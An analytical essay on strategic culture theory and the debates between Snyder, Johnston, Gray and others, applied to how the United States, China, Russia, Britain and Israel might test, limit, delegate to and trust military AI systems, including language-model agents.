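# National strategic culture and the testing of military AI

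## What strategic culture is and how military AI is tested

Strategic culture is the set of lasting beliefs and habits in a state's security community about when and how to use force. This community consists of the ministers, officers, officials and advisers who run or shape the state's defence. According to the theory, two such communities can face the same threat with the same weapons and still choose differently because they have drawn different lessons from their histories and geographies. Armed forces now have to decide how thoroughly to test artificial intelligence, what to forbid it to do, which decisions to give it and how far to rely on it. Because these choices involve force and risk, inherited beliefs about both might well affect them.

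Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a study for the American research institute RAND, coined the term "strategic culture" to explain why Soviet leaders might not fight a limited nuclear war by American rules. Snyder used it to mean the ideas, ingrained emotional reactions and habits that a country's strategists share and have learned through teaching or by copying one another. Kuznar, Heath and Popp (2023), in *Strategic Culture*, reviewed 22 published definitions for the US Joint Staff and settled on one close to Snyder's, but counted only repeated, traditional behaviour as part of the culture. Without that restriction the theory is circular, because if everything a state does with its forces belongs to its culture, then culture can "explain" anything the state does. It would also be circular to infer a cautious culture from cautious AI testing and then use that culture to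 explain the testing. Even with careful definitions, scholars dispute how much the concept explains, and Adamsky (2022), in *Strategic Culture*, concedes that its effect on national strategy is hard to isolate.

Strategic culture concerns what the people who handle force have learned about it, and implies nothing about the temperament of the average citizen. It is easily confused with national character, the older and broader idea that a whole people shares a typical personality. During the Second World War the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Ruth Benedict used the idea of national character to study American, Japanese and Soviet ways of war, reasoning from how each society raised its children.

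Organisational culture belongs to one service, branch or agency, and it can change while the state's outlook stays the same. Mansoor and Murray, in *The Culture of Military Organizations*, give the example of the Royal Navy, which expected captains to act on their own initiative at Trafalgar in 1805 but whose captains showed none at Jutland in 1916. Throughout, Britain treated the sea as a highway and built its strategy on that view. Another chapter of the book argues that strategic culture sets the limits within which a military's organisational culture works. It also derives strategic culture from "ethnic and national characteristics", which reintroduces much of the idea of national character.

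Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how armed forces should organise and fight, and a general staff can replace it with a new edition. American doctrine in the 1970s included limited nuclear war, in which both sides would limit their targets and weapons. Snyder argued that deep-rooted Soviet beliefs conflicted with such restraint, so the doctrine might fail against people who had never accepted its premises.

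Current policy can change even faster. On 5 June 2026, a US presidential memorandum ordered an update of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Beliefs that changed that quickly would hardly count as culture. In *Out of the Wilderness*, Gray (2006) reserved the word for strongly held assumptions, as opposed to opinion and fashion, while allowing that the trauma of war can radically change even those assumptions.

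### The kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI in the modern sense. A munition that circles an area and dives on any radar signal matching its list is following fixed rules, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that Pentagon officials do not expect every autonomous weapon to use AI. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the think tank CNAS, cites a wartime case close to each: basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine, and Israel's reported use of AI for targeting in Gaza.

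The newest kind is the language-model agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a large AI model plus software that gives it a memory, a set of tools and a control loop that breaks a task into steps. A person gives the agent an objective without specifying how to reach it. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, in which such agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. This is nominally decision support, but an agent that chooses which sources to query also determines part of what the commander knows, and so takes over some of the decision without anyone having ordered it.

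International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people also routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and "agentic" systems. These labels matter for testing because they determine which guidance applies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), for example, excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The same recognition software can therefore fall under different guidance depending on whether its output is displayed on a screen or guides a warhead.

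### One system, from requirement to service

Suppose an army wants a camera on a drone to pick out tanks. (The sequence below is roughly the American one; other states may divide it up differently, and how independent their testers are is a separate matter.)

A military AI project starts with a requirement, which must be specific enough to test. "Find tanks reliably" is too vague. A testable version would be "find nine in ten tanks at three kilometres, by day and night, with no more than one false alarm an hour", though someone must still decide whether a burnt-out tank counts. Writing the requirement in this detail reveals what the buyers have not decided, including whether they mind missed tanks or false alarms more, and whether the output goes to an analyst or straight to a munition. If it goes to a munition that attacks by itself, American rules require an additional review before formal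 development begins. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise judgement over the use of force, that it accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that there is a realistic test plan.

Developmental testing comes next, while changes are still fairly cheap. Engineers and government testers try to find out what the system can do and where it fails. Suppose they show it 10,000 pictures, of which 100 contain a tank. It flags 180 pictures and is right about 90 of them. It has found 90% of the tanks (testers call this recall), but half its alarms are false (its precision is 50%). It has made 100 errors in 10,000 pictures, so its accuracy is 99%. A system that never flagged anything would also make 100 errors and score 99%. A single headline figure is therefore close to useless here, and developmental testing can show this before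 anyone builds a tactic around it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that average and worst-case performance usually need separate tests, with planned trials for the average and a deliberate search for failures for the worst case.

In operational testing, typical users operate the system under conditions close to those of combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to hold back data that the developers never see, with unfamiliar examples mixed in among familiar ones. Otherwise a high score might only mean that the system had already been exposed to the test examples. Testers also study whether operators can predict what the system will do, notice when it has left the conditions it was built for, and step in. With the tank-finder, the army might learn at this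 stage that crews have started to ignore the alarm because they are tired of it being wrong half the time.

Lawyers then ask whether the army may use the system, and where. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A legal review won't find a software fault, but it can show that an error that looks tolerable is unacceptable because of what the system misidentifies. If the system's false alarms are mostly tractors, the lawyers may accept it in an empty desert and refuse it in farmland at harvest time. It helps to involve them before the design is fixed. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on weapons reviews, starts from the familiar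 observation that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can adapt. That pace is a serious problem for a review that covers one particular version of a system.

Someone has to approve a system before it is fielded. Richard and colleagues separate testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. They separate both from the decision to field, which also weighs need, cost and schedule and usually rests with someone outside the test organisation. That person should have assurance, meaning documented grounds for confidence that the system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Assurance requires a claim, evidence, and an argument for why evidence gathered on a test range supports a claim about a war. The decision shows how much doubt the authority will accept and little new about the system, so approval is the stage where culture is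 most likely to have an effect.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in service, and it can catch developments that no test range could stage, such as an enemy who has learned to hang nets over the gun barrels. The American manual calls for the means to detect drift in incoming data, disengage a misbehaving system and return to an earlier version. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) likewise treats maintaining assurance as a separate phase, after preparing for it and establishing it.

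### Why learned systems are harder to test

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a tester can read them. The tank-finder gets its rules from training. Developers give it labelled pictures and correct its mistakes until they become rare. The result may be hundreds of millions of numbers, few of which have any plain meaning. The Department of Defense's guidebook compares such systems with aircraft. An aircraft that flies well at two neighbouring altitudes will almost certainly fly well between them, and engineers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. For most learned systems, no theory predicts where performance will change suddenly. A very small change in the input can flip the output, so good results at two test points are weak evidence of how the system will perform between them.

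Conditions also change. If the developers took all their pictures in a dry summer, a test drawn from those pictures cannot show how the system will perform in snow.

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean roughly 100 failures in 10,000 uses. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of failure-free trials, so testers would need about 3,000 such trials to lower it to one in a thousand and about 30,000 to lower it to one in ten thousand.

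The limit depends heavily on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials are really 30 flights with ten nearly identical pictures from each, the army may have something closer to 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. The limit also applies only to conditions included in the trials.

Updates make the problem worse, because the 300 trials tested a version that the army may no longer be using. Retraining the system to recognise a new tank can damage its performance on an old one, so testers have to repeat at least some of the earlier work. Agents that keep a memory may change even without an update. Richard and colleagues imagine one that maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea from watch to watch, passing on its own inferences along with real observations. Its behaviour changes with what it has stored, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts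 a retest.

How many of a machine's errors get past a human operator also depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. This bias varies with fatigue, workload and training. If a system errs in 5% of cases, an alert operator who catches four in five errors lets through 1%. The same operator, tired after a difficult night, might catch only one in five and let through 4%. A test of the same software with rested volunteers would have measured only the 1% rate.

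Agents are harder to test this way because they work in chains of steps, each feeding the next. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, an agent will complete a fifty-step task correctly only about 60% of the time. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO sources, and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. In one of their examples, an agent proposes two unit transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, while the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type would class both as "reassignment" and might test only the harmless one. Their argument rests on how agents work rather than on trials of fielded systems, but the official guidance gives little reason to doubt it. The 2024 American manual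 on operational testing expressly excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

### Four outcomes

A defence ministry still has to decide what to do with these figures. Given the same 300 clean trials, one ministry might field the tank-finder at once and another might demand 3,000. This is a difference in testing, which covers how much evidence a state requires, who gathers it, and whether those people can hold a system back. Limits are what the rules forbid or reserve for a person, however well the machine has performed. Delegation is how much decision-making authority commanders actually give to machines, which may be more or less than the rules allow. Trust is the willingness of operators, officers and the public to rely on the result.

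These four can vary independently. A state might test heavily because it plans to delegate a lot, and a crew might switch off a system that every authority above it has approved.

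## Whether culture explains military behaviour

### The problem Snyder was working on

In a 1977 study, Jack Snyder warned about American plans for limited nuclear war, which would stay limited only if Moscow also showed restraint. Analysts of the time often relied on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else chooses. *Strategic Culture: More Problems than Prospects* (Echevarria, 2013) recounts Snyder's objection that these models treated the opponent as a "generic strategist", without culture or preconceptions. Real Soviet leaders might prefer to limit the damage by destroying as many American weapons as they could, rather than count on the Americans to hold back.

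Whether a leader escalates can depend heavily on how likely they think the enemy is to show restraint, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a country suffers 1 unit of destruction in a limited exchange, it might suffer 10 in a full war when the enemy escalates first and 6 when it escalates first itself. A leader who thinks the enemy's restraint will hold with probability *q* expects to lose *q* + 10(1 − *q*) by holding back, against a certain 6 by escalating. Holding back is better only if *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. A leader who puts *q* at 70% expects to lose 3.7 by holding back, and so does. One who puts it at 20% expects to lose 8.2 that way, and so escalates. Both leaders are rational and dread the same outcomes, but they differ in what they expect of the enemy. People can pick up that expectation from their teachers and their country's history as well as from intelligence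 reports.

Snyder attached three caveats to the study. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, deep-rooted beliefs could still change, if slowly, and the temptations and constraints of an actual crisis might matter regardless of doctrine. The third caveat is hard to apply because it requires separating the effect of culture from the effect of the situation, and scholars have argued ever since about whether anyone can do that.

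### Four generations of theory

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard scholar of Chinese strategy, divides the work that followed into generations. *Caveat Emptor* (Johnston 2023) describes a first generation of scholars who wrote in the 1970s and 1980s and defined culture to include both thought and action. They held that each nation had its own dominant beliefs about force. Johnston objects that they counted everything as culture, so nothing could prove them wrong, and that they easily resorted to stereotypes.

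A second generation of scholars, also in the 1980s, studied cultural language as a tool that leaders use to make violence against an enemy look legitimate. On this view, leaders make a choice for other reasons and use culture to justify it, so culture doesn't explain the choice.

Johnston belongs to the third generation of strategic culture scholars, from the 1990s, which narrowed culture to taken-for-granted ideas about what military force is for and how well it works. Johnston admits that this generation concentrated on grand strategy, which is how a state uses all its means to pursue its political aims. The fourth generation, since about 2000, has added shared identity, smaller states, armed groups and the possibility of cultural change. Johnston finds its work too eclectic and says it still concentrates on national culture, though it acknowledges subcultures.

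Poore (2003), in *What is the context?*, found little of the progress that the word "generation" implies, only writers with different aims using the same term. According to Lock (2010), in *Refining Strategic Culture*, Snyder came to treat culture as an explanation of last resort.

### From an experience to a decision

Culture can produce a military decision only through several steps, and a cultural explanation can fail at any of them. Soviet air defence during the Cold War is a useful case. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes how James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became US defence secretary, tried to understand why Moscow put vast resources into territorial air defences that were becoming obsolete.

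The chain starts with a formative experience, and the obvious candidate here is the German invasion of 1941, which destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. Soviet officers could have concluded from the invasion that they must guard their airspace, that they should strike first next time, or that they should never again trust a pact. Lock objects that neither Johnston nor Gray properly explains how people turn experiences into a tradition. This gap is serious because an analyst who already knows what a state did later can always pick the lesson that fits.

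Enough people in the security community must then come to share the belief. Johnston looks for evidence of this in the metaphors and historical analogies that officials use, and in statements of cause and effect that they take for granted, such as "if you want peace prepare for war". He also notes which statements are consistently missing, since they may point to options that nobody considers.

The shared beliefs must produce ranked preferences. Johnston derives the ranking from three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. Johnston calls a community hyper-militarist if it answers "high" to all three and hyper-pacifist if it answers "low" to all three. A vague liking for defence is compatible with almost any budget, but if a general staff ranks air defence above new missiles, the ranking predicts which of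 the two it will protect when money runs short.

Military choices also have causes other than culture. Johnston lists organisational routines, domestic opposition, leaders' personalities and the adversary's actions. Schlesinger concluded that non-rational influences had combined with economic and technical limits. Moscow's early reliance on regional-range nuclear weapons, for example, could look like a habit of mind left over from a land invasion, but such weapons were also easier to deploy for a country with limited resources and little experience of advanced research.

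The belief lasts only if the choice reinforces it. Officers who made their careers in air defence go on to teach at the academies and sit on promotion boards, where they may favour juniors who think as they do. Twomey (2008), in *Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security*, notes that military organisations can enforce conformity through promotion, education and exclusion, while nations have no comparable means. Reinforcement should therefore work better inside a service than across a state. But within a service, self-interest is another rival explanation, since a large air-defence service will fight for its budget whatever its country's history.

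### Whether culture includes behaviour

Gray and Johnston disagree about whether military behaviour is itself part of strategic culture. Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, counts a community's preferred methods of operation as culture, along with its ideas and habits of mind. Johnston, as quoted by Lock, defines culture as a system of symbols, such as analogies and metaphors, that creates lasting preferences by making some uses of force seem uniquely realistic. He leaves behaviour out of the definition so that culture can be used to explain it.

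Suppose an analyst lists heavy spending on air defence as a feature of Soviet strategic culture and then uses that culture to explain the spending. The explanation is circular, because the spending is part of what it cites as the cause. No evidence could disprove it, either. If Moscow had scrapped its air defences in 1960, the analyst would have recorded a culture that adapts quickly to new weapons and used that to explain the decision.

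Johnston avoids this problem by collecting evidence on ideas separately from evidence on conduct. Our analyst could read Soviet staff-college texts from before 1955, work out how they ranked air defence against missiles, and only then look at the budgets. If the texts ranked air defence first and the money went elsewhere, the theory would have failed in that case. Johnston similarly tested ideas from classic military texts against the practice of Ming China's military leaders. In Gray's summary, at least one of the cultures Johnston identified there was more a set of ideals than a guide to action. A researcher who counted ideas and actions together from the start would have had trouble noticing that.

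Gray replies that the separation misrepresents the subject, and compares Johnston to a doctor who thinks of body and mind as entirely separable. Every strategist grew up in a culture, so every decision bears some mark of one, including decisions that go against the national tradition. One of Gray's examples is Britain, a maritime power that raised a mass army to fight on the continent in the First World War. Gray concedes that culture doesn't explain why Britain did this, but argues that it explains why the role felt so foreign and helps explain why so many Britons concluded afterwards that their country should never do it again. On this account, observers study culture to understand what behaviour means, which Gray considers a more modest and more achievable aim than prediction.

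But the British example damages Gray's case. If culture didn't send the army to France, something else did, presumably German power and French need, and an analyst can compare that cause with culture after all. According to Poore, Johnston made much the same point in reply, charging that Gray had "accidentally" conceded that behaviour is separable from culture. Gray had deliberately gone some way towards conceding this in the 1999 article, which allows that it might be better to restrict "culture" to ideas and preferences and to call the behaviour "style". In 2006 Gray professed sympathy for Johnston's dilemma, but not for the solution. Johnston's reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), also plays down the distance between them: both think strategic cultures are independent of material power and critical to how groups think and act on questions of force.

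Poore thinks Gray should not have conceded that geography, budgets and enemy tanks are causes independent of culture. If strategists see the world through culture, these things only mean something to them through culture too. Poore finds the same mistake in Gray's claim that people under pressure fall back on "cultural instinct", which implies that they are less cultural when calm. Poore argues instead for "context all the way down", and openly accepts that this makes the tautology unavoidable. On this view, scholars should describe particular cases closely. Poore also doubts Johnston's programme, asking how anyone could measure a culture or establish why its influence arises when it does.

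Poore's position is consistent, but it is little help in working out whether culture made a difference, that is, whether a state with other beliefs would have decided otherwise. Answering that requires something like Johnston's separation of culture from behaviour. Gray's approach suits the reasonable but different question of what a decision meant to the people who made it.

Kuznar and colleagues take a middle course by restricting themselves to patterned behaviour. They note that behaviour can reinforce culture, and insist that the concept must predict some behaviour to be useful. This can work if the analyst strictly separates evidence from predictions by date, for example by using conduct before 1990 as evidence of the culture and conduct after 1990 to test the predictions. But a state may repeat its behaviour only because its borders and enemies have stayed the same, so the analyst also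 needs evidence of what its strategists believed. For military AI, the analyst would look for those beliefs in material that predates the AI policies or concerns other weapons.

### Change, similarity and power

Echevarria's general objection to strategic culture is that it explains neither change over time nor similarity between states. The argument about similarity is the stronger of the two. Countries fight wars as allies, they went through the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution together, and Russian and Western cultures influenced each other for centuries. A researcher who looks for national differences will find them, and may never ask how much the countries have in common.

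In Twomey's example, Snyder traced a Soviet preference for striking first to a history of frequent invasion, but other scholars have found a similar preference in China, and the United States took to preventive war after a single attack in 2001. If such different histories lead to the same preference, it is hard to see how any one country's history explains it. Johnston warns of "maximum difference imaging", the assumption that an enemy thinks very differently from us, and considers the United States and China especially prone to it. Americans credit the Chinese with a gift for long-term strategy and deception, while the Chinese see Americans as seeking hegemony and themselves as inherently peaceful. Johnston proposes naming cultures by type instead of by country. An analyst would then say that China's present decision-makers have a certain type of culture, which Americans might share.

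Echevarria is less convincing on change. Snyder described Soviet beliefs as semi-permanent, and Echevarria answers that a thing can be temporary or permanent but not both. But many things last for decades and then end, and a theory can account for them if it specifies roughly how long they last and what ends them. Theorists of culture rarely do this. Gray holds that anything a country can reshape within a decade hardly deserves to be called culture, yet he makes an exception for severe shocks. Unless someone specifies in advance which shocks count as severe, his claim will fit any historical record.

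A better example from Echevarria is Robert Kagan's 2002 claim that Americans are from Mars and Europeans from Venus. Echevarria says this was perhaps true of George W. Bush's administration but not of the ones immediately before and after it, so Kagan may have described a policy and called it a culture. Echevarria also finds Snyder's original definition hopelessly broad, but quotes it without the words that limit it to nuclear strategy. Twomey's article quotes the definition more fully, including Snyder's view that habitual behaviour in strategy is largely cognitive. This view puts Snyder closer to Johnston than the usual account of the first generation suggests.

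A culture could be distinctive and long-lived and still add nothing to what power and threat already explain. Michael Desch raised this issue in *Culture Clash* (1998), which compared cultural theories with realism, the school that explains what states do mainly by power and threats. Gray reports that Desch judged the Cold War work on culture largely discredited but credited it with clear predictions that researchers could test against events and rival theories. Johnston, by contrast, had called the same work untestable. Gray replies to Desch that the people who practise realism have a culture too. That is true, but if every decision-maker has a culture, having one can't explain why two of them decided differently. A difference between their cultures could explain it, but only where differences in power and threat don't already.

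Studies of strategic culture often cite postwar Japan's reluctance to use force. If a pacifist culture would make that policy 90% likely, and being an island with a superpower ally would also make it 90% likely, then observing the policy gives no reason to prefer either explanation. If Japan's geography and alliance alone would make the policy only 30% likely, the same observation would favour culture by three to one.

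Twomey's main criticism is that the best-known examples are uninformative. Critics have shown that Japan's position can explain its policy. The China that Johnston studied behaved much as realists would expect. Gray says that Germany and Russia fight poorly at sea for cultural reasons, but also mentions their chronic difficulty in reaching the open ocean, which might be enough to explain it.

Cultural explanations do no better where the theories disagree. Twomey examined China's nuclear strategy and its policy towards North Korea. Chinese tradition offers many ideas relevant to these areas, about first strikes, hierarchy between states and the merits of defence, but none had meaningfully shaped policy. Twomey considers these easy tests for cultural explanations and the failure damning. That may be too harsh, because a tradition with so many themes does not yield one clear prediction. The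 results do suggest that researchers can disprove a cultural explanation if they define it tightly enough. Twomey is much more positive about studies of single military organisations, several of which behaved in ways that could be predicted from their own habits but not from realism.

### Competing cultures inside one state

Alan Bloomfield argues that most models of strategic culture are too coherent, too continuous, or both. A single consistent culture cannot explain a state's occasional inconsistent acts, and a culture that hardly changes cannot explain changes in its policy. In *Australia's Strategic Culture*, Bloomfield (2011) therefore divides a national culture into subcultures that compete for influence over decisions. Each subculture has its own view of which foreign states are friends and which are enemies, and that view affects how its members interpret geography, relative power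 and new technology.

Australia has had a school of forward defence, which favours meeting threats far from home alongside a powerful ally, and a school of continental defence, which favours concentrating on the country and its approaches. Several of the traditions Bloomfield identifies are at least a century old, which explains the continuity in policy. Policy changes when one tradition gains influence at another's expense. Johnston finds a similar mix in China, where a hyper-militarist outlook rooted in Maoism and Leninism exists alongside a more ordinary concern with national interest and a liberal belief in trade and international institutions.

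Three subcultures are a more believable picture of how a state works than a single culture, but they make the theory harder to test. A surprising decision counts against a theory that assumes one culture, but if there are three subcultures, it may only mean that a different one prevailed that year. If two subcultures would make opposite choices on each of ten yes-or-no decisions, an analyst who waits for each decision before naming the subculture behind it will be right all ten times. An analyst who has to name the subculture beforehand can be wrong, and would get about five right by tossing a coin.

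Bloomfield insists that the model is falsifiable, citing "latent" subcultures that were present in Australian debate but had little or no influence on decisions. Ted Hopf's study of Russia, which Bloomfield offers as a parallel, found four competing identities there in 1999, one of which had no discernible effect on foreign policy. So a researcher can find a subculture and still be wrong to think that it influenced decisions. But this defence only covers claims about the past, and prediction requires knowing which subculture will prevail next time.

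To recover some predictive power, an analyst would need to measure each school's influence independently of the decisions it is supposed to explain. Senior appointments or staff college reading lists might serve as measures. The forecast would then depend on which school held the key posts, and it would be short-lived because the next minister might bring in different people. Much of the original appeal of strategic culture was the prospect of more stable predictions.

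Bloomfield adds that the approach suits democracies best, or at least states where strategists argue in the open. That makes it harder to use for comparing the United States with China and Russia. Outsiders can follow the American debate over how far to trust a machine with a decision, and can see who gets appointed afterwards, but much of any such debate in China and Russia takes place out of public view. Chinese or Russian strategic culture may therefore look more uniform than American strategic culture simply because outsiders see less of it.

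## What national traditions and rival explanations predict

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, three armed forces adopted much the same guided bombs and missiles, along with the sensors and computers that found targets for them, but each did so in a different order. Military writers call this change a revolution in military affairs, meaning a shift in technology, organisation and ideas large enough to alter how wars are fought. In *The Culture of Military Innovation*, Adamsky (2010) argues that national culture explains the different orders. If so, culture could plausibly also shape how armed forces adopt AI.

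### Theory, technology and practice

The Soviet Union had the theory first. In *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Adamsky dates the start of the Soviet debate to around the mid-1970s, before the Western innovations had emerged. Soviet officers extrapolated from scientific progress to future battles and arrived at the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which would link sensors, automated command and long-range weapons so closely that finding a target and hitting it would become almost one act. But they lacked the material capacity to build it, as Farley (2010) points out in *Sunday Book Review*.

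The United States started with the hardware. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, combined its work on guided weapons and targeting in a project called Assault Breaker. American planners wanted to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies without matching them tank for tank, and most of them saw the new weapons as a better way of doing an existing job. *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky's chapter on the American case, shows that they had plenty of chances to recognise a larger change. The CIA translated a major Soviet work on the subject in 1974, and by the early 1980s its analysts could describe the reconnaissance-strike idea accurately. US intelligence nevertheless forecast that no combination of the new technologies would revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment,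 a small Pentagon advisory body, read the Soviet texts directly and took them seriously. Most of the American military accepted the Soviet view only after the Gulf War of 1991.

Israel used the weapons in battle before it had much theory about them. In the summer of 1982 its air force attacked Syrian air defences in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley with a combination of drones, airborne radar, jamming and guided missiles. According to *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs*, Adamsky's chapter on Israel, the air force destroyed 19 missile batteries in two hours and shot down more than 20 aircraft in the next few hours, without losing any of its own. The General Staff did not change its doctrine or organisation afterwards. Israel developed its theory in the 1990s, largely at a small military institute whose staff mixed Soviet and American ideas with systems theory and the vocabulary of postmodern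 architecture.

Adamsky traces these differences to styles of thought. Holistic thinkers attend to how a thing relates to its surroundings and expect contradiction and change. Analytical thinkers consider the thing apart from its surroundings, categorize it and apply rules to it. In his account, Soviet officers thought holistically and so noticed that war itself was changing, while American officers examined each weapon as a solution to a particular problem. Adamsky also blames American faith in technology, a belief that every problem has an engineering solution, a habit of judging foreigners by American standards, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff too weak to think for the four services together. For Israel, he cites informality, self-reliance and little respect for rules or rank.

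Differences in wealth and in how often countries fight would also produce the same three orders. Any country can write about a weapon, but only a rich one can build it, and a country that keeps fighting wars will use whatever it has. Sapolsky, in *Contemporary Military Innovation*, describes Soviet officers who feared a capability they could not match and assumed that the Americans would soon achieve everything the Soviets could imagine. A country that fears a richer enemy has good reason to theorise early, whatever its cognitive style.

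The three cases also influenced one another. The US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of the early 1980s resembled Soviet theory from the 1920s so closely that the historian John Erickson joked about copyright infringement. The Israeli institute borrowed from both countries, and from 1997 it met regularly with Marshall's office. Farley therefore regards the cases as parts of a single story and doubts that the theory could have predicted the outcomes.

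Soviet theory may not even have come first. The military historian Azar Gat notes that American and NATO planners were devising doctrines for the new weapons in the 1970s, at about the same time as Soviet theorists. Adamsky finds this persuasive but answers that the Western doctrines did not yet treat the change as revolutionary. The answer therefore depends partly on how radical an idea must be to count as theory.

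Marshall's office is the hardest case for Adamsky's argument. Adamsky calls it the exception that proved the rule, because its staff had consciously suppressed most of the traits of American strategic culture. But if a few dozen officials can choose to set aside a national style of thought, that style does not constrain anyone very strongly. Adamsky attributes the office's limited influence to its lack of command authority and budget control, and to its size, since a handful of people were doing what thousands did in Soviet academies and the General Staff. This organisational explanation might account for the American delay without any reference to cognitive style.

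### Extending the argument to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, Farrell and Payne expect culture to shape military AI within organisations, across nations and internationally. They see early signs of differences between the United States, Russia and China, but think that groups of states and scientific communities may eventually agree on what is appropriate and effective. They also ask whether AI will change strategic culture. If it does, an analyst who infers a country's culture from its recent AI documents may have cause and effect backwards.

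Having three levels makes the theory harder to refute, because an analyst who picks the level after seeing the evidence cannot be wrong. Bloomfield's competing subcultures create the same problem. The predictions below are about national culture, except where they mention a particular armed service.

Adamsky's evidence applies only indirectly to AI testing. *The Culture of Military Innovation* mainly concerns the stage at which officers speculate about new weapons, and covers the later stages of experimentation and use in much less depth. It has no chapter on Britain or China. The only basis for extending its argument to them is a passage that describes "Anglo-Saxon" thought as mainly inductive, working from cases to principles, and "Eastern" and Russian thought as mainly deductive. This passage is weak support for a claim about the Chinese military, and it is close to the exaggerated contrast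 between cultures that Johnston warns against.

Scholars disagree even about the Russian tradition. Solovyeva (2024), in an archival study of technology in Russian strategic culture, argues for long continuity. But Vershinin and Krivopalov (2024), in *Russian Strategic Culture in Retrospect*, argue that the Bolsheviks reinvented the state's strategic culture after 1917, when almost none of the old military and political elite kept any say in decisions. They present this as a hypothesis and concentrate on the country's top leaders, so engineers and staff officers may have preserved older habits. Their article is still a reason to base predictions about Russia on Soviet material and to be suspicious of any that start from the tsarist period.

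It also contains a detail that fits poorly with Adamsky's contrast. Adamsky identifies the Swiss-born theorist Antoine-Henri Jomini, who reduced war to a few simple principles, as a major source of the analytical American style. Vershinin and Krivopalov find a preference for Jomini's approach in Stalin, who heavily annotated the books of one of Jomini's followers and left a copy of Clausewitz's *On War* practically untouched. Stalin died two decades before the debate that Adamsky studied, so this does not settle the matter, but it suggests that an analyst could assemble a different Russian tradition from equally genuine evidence.

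With those reservations, Adamsky's traits yield predictions for the four outcomes. Rules should be general in what anthropologists call high-context cultures, where people leave much for the listener to infer, and detailed in low-context cultures, where people spell things out. Hierarchical societies should keep decisions near the top. A military that values practice over theory should start testing before it has settled how to use the system.

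Each entry in the table is relative to the other four countries. An asterisk means that the same tradition also supports the opposite prediction.

| Country | Testing | Limits | Delegation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Extensive and numerical, with each service running its own* | Detailed written procedures | Wide, especially where a machine replaces a person in danger* | High, particularly in the air force and navy |
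| China | Directed from the top, starting from a concept of future war | General principles that leave much unsaid | Narrow, with senior officers keeping decisions* | Follows approval from above* |
| Russia | Directed from the top, with theory well ahead of trials | General principles that leave much unsaid | Narrow, with senior officers keeping decisions* | Follows approval from above* |
| Britain | Practical trials before a settled theory | Detailed written procedures | Fairly wide* | No clear prediction |
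| Israel | Short, with much of it in combat units* | Few fixed rules and many exceptions | Wide, with junior commanders deciding* | High for whatever worked in the last war |

### Traditions that support opposite predictions

Adamsky describes American culture as combining a respect for measurement with a taste for novelty and quick results. Respect for measurement should lead to more trials, but impatience should reduce their number. American traditions also conflict over how much to delegate to machines. Americans have long preferred to risk machines instead of soldiers, which favours delegating more, but they also value individual initiative, which is a reason to leave decisions with the officer on the spot. Grouping Britain with America as "Anglo-Saxon" makes British delegation equally hard to predict.

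In a hierarchical army, a general who distrusts junior officers may refuse to delegate decisions to subordinates or machines, but might also welcome a machine that carries out orders exactly and never improvises. Operators' trust in machines is also hard to predict. Operators who respect rank may rely on any system their superiors have approved, while holistic thinkers should quickly notice when a machine has ignored the context.

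A junior Israeli officer with little respect for authority may adopt an AI tool without waiting for permission, or may question its recommendations as freely as a colonel's. Writers disagree about what the Israeli tradition is. Sapir's *What the Pentagon Can Learn from the IDF* describes a military that values relevance over perfection and applies lessons from one front to another almost at once. An article in The Jerusalem Post also praises a "build fast, deploy faster" ethos. But an opinion piece in the same newspaper criticizes the Israeli military for developing its capabilities from the top down and, in peacetime, adopting innovations far too slowly.

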